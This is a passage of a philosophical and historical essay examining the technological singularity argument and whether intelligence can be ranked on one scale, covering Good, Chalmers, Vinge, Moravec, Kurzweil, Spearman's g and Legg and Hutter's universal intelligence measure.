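# The technological singularity and the assumption that intelligence is a single scale

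## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what "smarter than humans" can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines drive technological change faster than people can predict or control. Most writers who expect a singularity think an intelligence explosion will cause it, with machines designing better machines, which then design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good described that mechanism in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the word "singularity". By 2026, heads of AI companies were applying the word to the present. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that July that the world was now in the singularity, though he also described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

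The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished several senses of the word. Loosely, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Very strictly, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. Suppose that designers running on computers need two years of their own working time to double computing speed, and that each doubling makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this short of infinity, but thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit. He uses the word in an intermediate sense, to mean I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not computing speed also runs away.

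Chalmers therefore calls the explosion itself the "singularity". In the 2020 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Vincent Müller put more weight on what follows, a period in which AI development is out of human control and hard to predict. The explosion and the loss of control are distinct, since people might manage to steer an intelligence explosion or might lose control of machines without one. After several years of bringing advocates and critics into one volume, Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that the careful accounts all contain an acceleration in some quantity, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence.

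Superintelligence is defined by performance across domains, which are classes of tasks on which performance can be compared, such as Go, poker, proving theorems or writing software. Narrow AI performs well in one or a few domains and cannot act outside them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot submit a legal chess move even with the board in plain view of its camera, and notes that the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment. It comes in degrees, and people have less of it than they may suppose, since nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Whether it is one ability or several is disputed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who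 in 2014 reserved the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest".

### The argument in steps

Good's reasoning comes out as four steps. The italics mark the places where intelligence figures as one quantity.

1. People build a machine *as intelligent as* a human being, and soon afterwards one that is *more intelligent*.
2. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so this machine can design a machine *more intelligent than any* that people could design.
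3. The new machine does the same in its turn, and the process repeats, with each generation *further ahead* of the last.
4. In the end the machines are *so far ahead* that people can no longer predict or control what happens.

Chalmers's version has three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI should lead to AI+ because most ways of building a human-level machine, such as a learning algorithm, will leave room for improvement, and that AI+ should lead to AI++ because of Good's point about design.

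All three definitions depend on comparing overall intelligence, and the mouse example also depends on comparing distances between levels of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence that can be compared between systems, and he proceeds on the "simplifying assumption" that some measure gives every system a value. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly writes that Good's claim makes most sense if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. Thorstad has some sympathy with people who doubt this, but grants it for the sake of argument and instead disputes the growth that the hypothesis presupposes.

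Some steps depend on the single-scale assumption more than others. Step 2 requires only one ability, so a machine that designed machines better than any engineer would satisfy it even if it played poker badly. Step 3 requires much more, because it depends on the size of each gain. Chalmers calls the crucial premise a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore confines the argument to measures that fit ordinary intuitions about who is smarter and by how much. Step 4 makes a different leap, from a lead in "intelligence" to a lead in whatever decides who is in control, which might be strategy, persuasion, weapons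 design or something nobody has thought to test.

Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version starts with an ability G, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems that have G. It adds another ability H that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, and assumes that a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and no war, ban or lack of motivation stops the process, then G explodes and H rises with it.

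This version does not assume a single scale of intelligence, which is an improvement. It depends instead on the link between G and H, which has to be argued for separately for each ability. Chalmers thinks the link is likelier to hold for scientific ability than for happiness, and he calls the general extent of such correlations a substantive open question. He still expects enough of them to make an explosion interesting, partly because G could lead to H indirectly. For example, a superb programmer that is poor at chemistry might still be able to build a good chemist.

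### Three claims in one phrase

"Machines will be smarter than humans" can stand for at least three claims, and discussions of the singularity often slide between them.

- (a) Every mind, human or artificial, has a place on one line from less to more intelligent. This is the single-scale assumption.
- (b) A machine could be at least as good as people in every domain and better in at least one. This is dominance.
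- (c) Machines have already beaten people in some domains, and this is evidence that they will go on to win in the rest.

The single-scale assumption puts minds in a total order, while dominance puts them in a partial order. In a total order, for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie, as when parcels are ranked by weight. In a partial order, some pairs can't be ranked and aren't tied either. Parcels are ordered this way if one counts as bigger only when it is at least as heavy *and* at least as long as the other, and exceeds it in weight or length. Many pairs can still be ranked under this rule, but with a short, heavy parcel and a long, light one, neither is bigger and they are not equal. Dominance likewise leaves some pairs of minds unranked.

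Anyone can rank things that differ in several ways by inventing a formula, such as weight plus length. So the single-scale assumption is only interesting if some formula is the right one, or at least better than its rivals. The following example shows how much the choice of formula matters. A person and two AI systems have scores out of 100 in three domains, and the last three columns combine those scores with different weights.

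| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System X | 95 | 20 | 60 | 58.3 | 43 | 73 |
| System Y | 60 | 55 | 70 | 61.7 | 59 | 61 |

System Y dominates the person: it is ahead in all three domains, so it scores higher whatever the weights. One can therefore call Y the better performer without settling what intelligence is. Whether System X beats the person depends on the weights. With equal weights X wins by 58.3 to 50, but with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 it loses by 43 to 50. If domains 1 and 3 always count equally, X falls behind once domain 2 carries more than about 48 per cent of the total weight. The ranking of X and Y also depends on the weights. Y leads in two of the weighted columns and X in the other, although the abilities of both systems are the same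 in every column.

Even people who agreed on the weights could still disagree about whether X is smarter than the person. If the weights stay equal but we average the logarithms of the scores and convert the result back, a very low score pulls the average down more, and X now gets 48.5, just under the person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that one can sort tasks into types, weight the types and compute that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, will always give a very different answer.

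Dominance does not require choosing weights, but it still depends on the choice of domains. Suppose domain 2 consists of two skills, and the person scores 50 in both while Y scores 70 in one and 40 in the other. Y's average there is still 55, but Y no longer dominates the person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is any non-arbitrary way to list the possible goals and environments. If they are right, a claim of dominance always means dominance over some particular list. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" reduces the problem by allowing a few exceptions and excluding tasks that nobody cares about, but it leaves unclear how many exceptions are too many.

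It also matters which people the machine has to beat. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky graded performance within a domain from subhuman through "par-human" (roughly as good as most people) up to "strongly superhuman" (better than every human by a significant margin). A system could dominate the average person and still lose to a specialist in each domain. Yudkowsky counts a system as superintelligent only if it is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. He includes optimal performance because in games like tic-tac-toe even a perfect player can only draw against a careful human. Apart from requiring a wide margin, this definition is very nearly dominance, and it uses no overall score.

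### Who needs the single scale

In the 2020 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents form a total order, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. This looks about half right for Bostrom. He defines superintelligence domain by domain and allows for more than one kind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant part of his book, a "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual work that people cannot, without necessarily being better or faster at the work they can do. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote a passage in which he follows a machine's capability up to a human baseline, then to parity with all of humanity combined, and then far past it. So the same book has a definition close to dominance and a story of growth along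 a single scale, and accepting the definition does not commit a reader to the story.

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence agree that intelligence is not a single scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say so plainly in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies their book on the dangers of superintelligence, and they deny that their case depends on such a scale. They point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. I find no fault in this as a defence of claim (b).

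The comparison shows that one kind of mind can far surpass another even though no single number describes either. It gives no reason to think that a machine that surpasses humans in a few domains will soon surpass them in the others.

Another defence is that a scale can be useful without being true. Samuel Allen Alexander, who proposed a formal intelligence measure for machines, expected readers to object that one agent may be more intelligent in some ways and less in others. He agreed that "true intelligence probably is not a total ordering" but replied that the same holds for people, and psychologists still study IQ. The reply is fair but incomplete. An IQ score is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warns that correlations found in humans need not hold in artificial systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the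 example of language models, which score above the human average on IQ tests. It would be unreasonable to conclude from those scores alone that the models can do whatever a person with the same scores can do. Claim (c) depends on similar correlations among machines. These could be strong even if no single scale exists, for example because one training method improves many abilities together, but only evidence about machines can establish how strong they are.

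To plot intelligence over time, forecasters need a scale for the vertical axis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that without a linear ordering on that axis, whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence. An ordering is not enough, however. Thorstad notes that growth rates usually mean relative growth, on which a rise from 1 to 2 units equals a rise from 2 to 4, and such a comparison is meaningless unless the units and the zero point mean something. Suppose that system X came out last year and system Y this year. With equal weights the curve rises from 58.3 to 61.7, but with a weight of 0.6 on the first domain it falls from 73 to 61. Forecasters can instead plot a quantity that has its own units. Eden lists several that writers on the singularity have used, including computations per second per dollar and the growth rate of the economy. A forecaster who extends such a line still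 has to show how much another doubling of computing power will improve each ability.

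## 1904 to 2005: how a single scale entered the argument

### A general factor in people

The best evidence for a single scale of intelligence comes from people's test scores. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's rankings in school subjects, musical talent and telling apart tones of nearly the same pitch. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. The table gives the correlations he found at a preparatory school. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other.

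| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, and they tend to get smaller from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman proposed that each activity depends partly on a factor common to all of them and partly on something specific to that activity. If so, the correlation between two activities is the product of their correlations with the common factor. On this account, classics correlates well with everything because it depends heavily on the factor. The explanation can be tested by splitting four subjects into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations, for example classics with French times English with mathematics. The subjects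 can be paired in three ways, and a single common factor implies that all three products are equal. For the four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close to equal.

Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The words in brackets leave room for more than one cause, and he put off the question of what the function was. His chief result rested on only 22 boys. He argued that chance would not produce so large a correlation in millions of trials. That is a fair answer about chance, but it doesn't show that boys at one school resemble everybody else. Later testing has largely removed that doubt. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that scores on mental tests correlate positively in a variety of populations, whatever the exact task.

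Some of Spearman's bolder claims depended on a correction for measurement error. Errors weaken a correlation, so he divided the observed correlation between two things by the square root of the product of two other correlations, one for each thing, between repeated measurements of it. He tested the method on a man and a woman shooting at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The bands they hit correlated at only 0.52. But the man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and 0.52 divided by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 is almost exactly 1, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands. The same correction gave a correlation of about 1 between the common factor in the sensory tests and the common factor in the estimates of intelligence, and he concluded that the two were the same thing. However, one of his calculations came to 1.04, which is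 impossible for a true correlation, so the corrected figures are rough.

Psychologists now extract a general factor, written *g*, from much larger tables, but one can work a simple case by hand. Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and rescale each so that its variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) is 1. The total variance is then 3. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between people, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Because the correlations are all equal, each test gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is one third of 3 + 6 × 0.5, or 2, so a single score for each person accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

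Two thirds overstates how much the tests have in common, because even three unrelated tests have a first component with one third of the variance. The share also falls as tests are added, to 55 per cent for ten tests that all correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis proper excludes what is peculiar to each test, and in the three-test case the common factor accounts for half the variance. In real sets of tests, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test.

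### Other causes of the same correlations

A statistical summary need not correspond to any one thing in the brain. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). He noticed that Spearman had assumed that narrower factors, each common to only some of the tests, never overlap. If they do overlap, an orderly table like Spearman's can appear without a general factor. Thomson demonstrated this with dice to avoid psychological controversy.

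Three dice, A, B and C, can illustrate the idea. The score on test 1 is the total of A and B, the score on test 2 is the total of B and C, and the score on test 3 is the total of C and A. Any two tests share one of their two dice, so they correlate at 0.5, and the first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance, even though no die counts towards all three tests. The "general factor" is only the sum of the three dice. In Thomson's account of the mind, the dice correspond to many small independent abilities, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them.

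Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against this theory. Some very narrow tests depend on *g* as strongly as complex ones do, although they should draw on fewer bonds. Some tests that look unrelated, such as searching a picture and searching one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory implies a general decline.

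The dispute continues. Bartholomew and colleagues, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), found a modern version of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two give radically different pictures of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman, arguing that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point and that Thomson himself disavowed it as a description of how the mind physically operates.

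Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, which they call mutualism. Mental processes begin undeveloped and uncorrelated, and then help one another to grow. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. The equation comes from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

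Here xᵢ is the level of process i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly process j helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from all the other processes, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose three processes have limits that vary independently and equally from person to person, and every M between them is 0.2. Once growth stops, each pair of levels correlates at exactly 0.5. One common cause, overlapping samples and mutual help can therefore all produce the same table of correlations, and we cannot tell from the table which of them produced it.

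The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought a related criticism to a wide public in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He objected to "reification", which means treating a statistical summary as a real thing in the head. Thomson (1951) had also given a section of *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* to this danger. Gould's technical argument represents the three tests as arrows, with an angle of 60 degrees between two arrows standing for a correlation of 0.5. The general factor is an axis through the middle of the bundle. Turning the axes so that each runs close to one arrow describes the same scores equally well, without a general factor. The usual reply is that axes placed right along the arrows correlate with one another, so analysing those axes in turn produces a general factor again. This reply defends *g* as a summary of the scores, but the cause of *g* remains as uncertain as before.

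In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical and interpersonal intelligence. He relied on cases in which one ability is much stronger or weaker than the rest, as in people with brain injuries, child prodigies and savants. His critics point to the correlations between abilities, and in the school Spearman studied, even music correlated with classics at 0.63. These findings are compatible, because a correlation of 0.63 allows for exceptions such as the school's best musician, who Spearman remarked was far from standing high intellectually.

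### Why the factor does not carry over to machines

A general factor summarizes differences within a population. If everybody had the same scores, there would be no factor to extract, even if the scores were high. Chalmers's warning about carrying human correlations over to machines is therefore sound. If a calculator, a chess program and a theorem prover each score 1 in their own domain and 0 in the other two, any two domains correlate at −0.5 across the three machines, the reverse of the human example. None of the explanations for *g* gives a reason to expect otherwise, since the machines share no biology, draw on no common stock of abilities and did not develop through one skill helping another. Language models may well differ from such a collection.

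IQ units do not carry over either, because an IQ score measures where a person stands among other people, with 100 as the average and 15 points as one standard deviation. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and no sample of people could make that number meaningful.

### Good and Vinge

The early writers on the intelligence explosion did not start from mental tests. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, 2012) collects several forerunners. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves, and that this growth in complexity can become "explosive". Two years later Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control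 at some stage. Good had described an explosion in 1959, six years before his best-known paper.

That paper was Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires dominance, meaning that the machine is far better than every person at every intellectual activity, so it needs no common scale for chess and chemistry. The rest of his argument can do without a scale too, because "even better machines" can mean machines that are better at each activity, and "left far behind" can mean far behind in each. But avoiding a scale makes the definition very demanding, since a machine that out-designed every engineer but told dull stories would not qualify.

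Good also did not think that machines and people differed only in degree. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess today. He also wrongly thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

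A scale from lower to higher minds is much easier to find in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge predicted entities with greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. They might be computers, large networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved minds. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. To explain why progress would then accelerate out of control, he compared animals, people and machines. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations at much higher speeds, and the change would be as radical as the one separating people from the lower animals.

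Yet Vinge also saw that intelligence is more than speed. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. So even his account involves at least two quantities, and he could measure only speed. He admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe, but thought it the better guide to the world after the singularity.

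Vinge's 1993 essay mentions intelligence tests in passing. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top mark on any written intelligence test then in existence. He took this as a sign that computers were already amplifying human intelligence, but he still placed the singularity years away.

### Moravec's flood

In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) put animals, people and machines on an explicit scale. He likened industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computing power should bring robots with the senses and movement of a reptile.

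Seven years later, Moravec (1998) gave the scale a unit in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measuring minds in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. He began with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements in an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for a person. The same conversion gives about 100 MIPS for a housefly. He expected home computers to reach the figure for a person before 2030.

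His own figures show how poorly one number describes a mind. Imitating a person would take 100 million MIPS, but a person doing arithmetic manages less than a millionth of one MIPS, which is lower by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Computer scientists call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed the gap to evolution, which made people good at what long mattered for survival and left them weak at things far removed from it. A machine has no such history, so walking across a room, which people find effortless, may be very hard to program, while long division is trivial.

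He illustrated the contrast with an image that many later writers borrowed. Human abilities form a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. He said the water had covered the lowlands half a century earlier, had since reached the foothills, and at the current rate would cover the peaks within another half century.

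This is the clearest form of the domain-by-domain view, and it only partly relies on a single scale. The land has many places at different heights, so human ability is not one quantity, but the water has the same level everywhere. If that is right, a machine victory in the foothills is evidence that the sea is also rising towards the peaks. Moravec argued for a common level on the ground that computers are universal machines, whose potential extends uniformly over all tasks. But universality means only that a computer can run any program. Somebody still has to find the program, and that may be much harder for some tasks than for others.

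The picture also becomes harder to test if the meaning of height changes. The physicist Max Tegmark redrew it in 2017 with a caption, reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, in which elevation represents difficulty for computers. Lower ground then floods first by definition, so the order of flooding is no longer a prediction. A forecast would need an estimate of how difficult a task is for computers, made before they can do it, and Moravec's paradox is a reason not to use human effort as that estimate.

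The water on Moravec's map also stands for what computers in general can do, rather than what any single machine can do. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and in 1997 Deep Blue won at chess. The water was reaching both foothills, but neither program could do the other's task. Separate programs could in principle cover the entire landscape without any one of them matching a person at every task.

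### Deep Blue and the demotion of chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. According to Moravec, the machine used 256 special-purpose chips, examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and resigned early in the last. He reported signs of mind in the machine and spoke of an "alien intelligence". Its builders said it had no intelligence, only stored openings and endings, scoring rules tuned with the help of grandmasters, and raw speed.

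Chess soon went from a proof of intelligence to a standard example of narrow AI. Arithmetic had also stopped counting as proof of intelligence. According to Moravec, people hailed the first computers as "giant brains" because they did work that had previously required human intelligence and years of training. He thought the admiration faded partly because computers were so stupid at everything else, and partly because people could follow every small step of a calculation and saw nothing clever in it.

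Knowing how a machine works is not a good reason for the demotion, because it does not show that the machine lacks intelligence. Moravec points out that a human brain looks no more intelligent under a neurobiologist's microscope. Deep Blue's failure at everything except chess is a good reason. A grandmaster can usually also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game, so among people mastery of chess comes with many other abilities. Deep Blue's victory settled that it was skilled at chess, and showed that this skill does not require the other abilities.

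Within chess, by contrast, a single scale works well. Players' ratings predict how often one will beat another, and on Moravec's graph the best programs rise from about 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. But a chess rating doesn't correspond to any level of skill at medicine or even checkers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil recalled his earlier prediction that a computer would win the chess championship by 1998. He had written that people would then think more of computers, less of human thinking or less of chess, and that history suggested they would think less of chess. People revived the argument when machines won at Go between 2015 and 2018.

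### Kurzweil and the widening of narrow AI

Kurzweil saw the demotion of one task after another as a sign of progress. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described narrow AI as already widespread, with programs that read electrocardiograms, landed aircraft and spotted credit-card fraud. He expected such systems to become steadily less narrow until machines matched human intelligence by 2029, using computing power from faster hardware and methods learned from studying the brain. He dated the singularity to 2045 and repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

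Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a count of calculations per second. He put a human brain at 10¹⁶, and so ten billion brains at 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he projected, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount, it would each year create intelligence "one billion times more powerful" than all human intelligence in 2005. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a billion times as many calculations make a billion times as much intelligence. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a counterexample. Kurzweil's study of the brain might supply what the dog lacks, but then the date depends on the pace of neuroscience as well as the price of chips.

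"Less narrow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that computers collectively handle more and more tasks, or that a single system does. Kurzweil's examples from 2005 support the first reading. The program that read electrocardiograms could not land an aircraft, and the knowledge of heartbeats built into it could not be used to improve the program that looked for fraud.

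## 2007 to 2015: intelligence as a quantity that can grow, and the first objections

### One score over all environments

Kurzweil counted calculations and assumed that intelligence would keep pace with them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to measure intelligence itself, with one formula for people, dogs, flies, robots and chess programs. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and gave each part of it a mathematical meaning.

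An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins again and again, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this format. The agent's score is

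Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those that some program can describe. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit program.

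Legg and Hutter had two reasons for weighting environments in this way. One was that there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The other was Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it continues with 58. That is a wrong answer on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that likewise rewards agents, on average, for betting on simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. This objection seems fair, since a sensible way to choose between explanations is not necessarily a sensible way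 to decide which environments matter.

The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations scores higher, because it learns something in almost every environment. A version that also remembers the last two steps does better still, and so does one that plans two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would score, but they suspected that the human brain is so specialized for human senses that a person might not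 score much higher than some learning programs.

Legg and Hutter's measure is the single-scale assumption in its purest form. They counted it as a merit that the measure compares different agents "on a single scale", without reference to how any other agent performs. The measure is a definition rather than a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) set out to approximate it and acknowledged that a practical test is not straightforward to build.

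A high score is also a poor guide to usefulness on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would do better on roads but worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter must choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that fixes the language. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits to any program, equal to the length of a translator from one language to the other. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but it matters in Legg and Hutter's measure because each additional bit halves the weight given to an environment.

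Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, the shortest program for A is one bit long and the shortest for B is three, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score with weights 1/2 for A, 1/8 for B | Score with weights 1/8 for A, 1/2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
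| Agent Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

A difference of two bits in each program reverses the ranking, though neither agent has changed. The choice of reference machine affects the ranking just as the choice of weights did in the earlier example, where it determined whether system X was smarter or less smart than a person.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change with the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) still called the measure unbiased and objective. He withdrew much of that three years later, when Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the score is "entirely subjective", in the sense that a suitable reference machine can put almost any agent near the top.

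Their proof begins with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". They construct a machine on which one environment has a very short program and therefore a huge weight. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. Under those weights, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other weights can make AIXI score badly. Suppose nearly all the weight is on an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward for ever if it is any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1.

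Perhaps nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a natural machine to run ordinary programs without much translation doesn't rule out the rigged machine, because ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits to run on it. That machine can still make AIXI follow an arbitrary rule whenever AIXI's expected reward for doing so is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

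Leike and Hutter also proved that, over the class of all computable environments, no agent dominates another that behaves differently. AIXI, for example, does not dominate the agent that does nothing. Dominance does not require weighting the environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a point at which they choose different actions. Some computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives one of them the full reward forever and the other nothing. A second environment does the reverse, so neither agent dominates the other.

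Claims that machines will be at least as good as people "in every domain" therefore need a restricted list of domains. The restriction excludes little of interest, because hardly anyone cares about an environment whose only feature is that it punishes competence. But someone has to decide which domains belong on the list, because it can't be derived from mathematics.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems for optimization are better known and look even more damaging to the idea of general intelligence. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods perform equally well on average, so a method that beats another on some problems must lose to it on others by just as much in total.

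The same is true of prediction. Two forecasters see the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s. One always predicts that the third digit will repeat the second, and the other always predicts that it will differ. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, each forecaster is right in four of them, and so is any other forecaster, regardless of intelligence.

Now suppose the world has some structure, with 000 and 111 each having a probability of 1/4 and the other six sequences 1/12 each. The forecaster who expects repetition is now right two thirds of the time, and the one who expects change one third. In the actual world, objects mostly stay where they are and the same physical laws hold from one day to the next, so expecting regularities improves predictions. A learner that exploits them can beat a rival at nearly everything people care about without contradicting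 the theorems.

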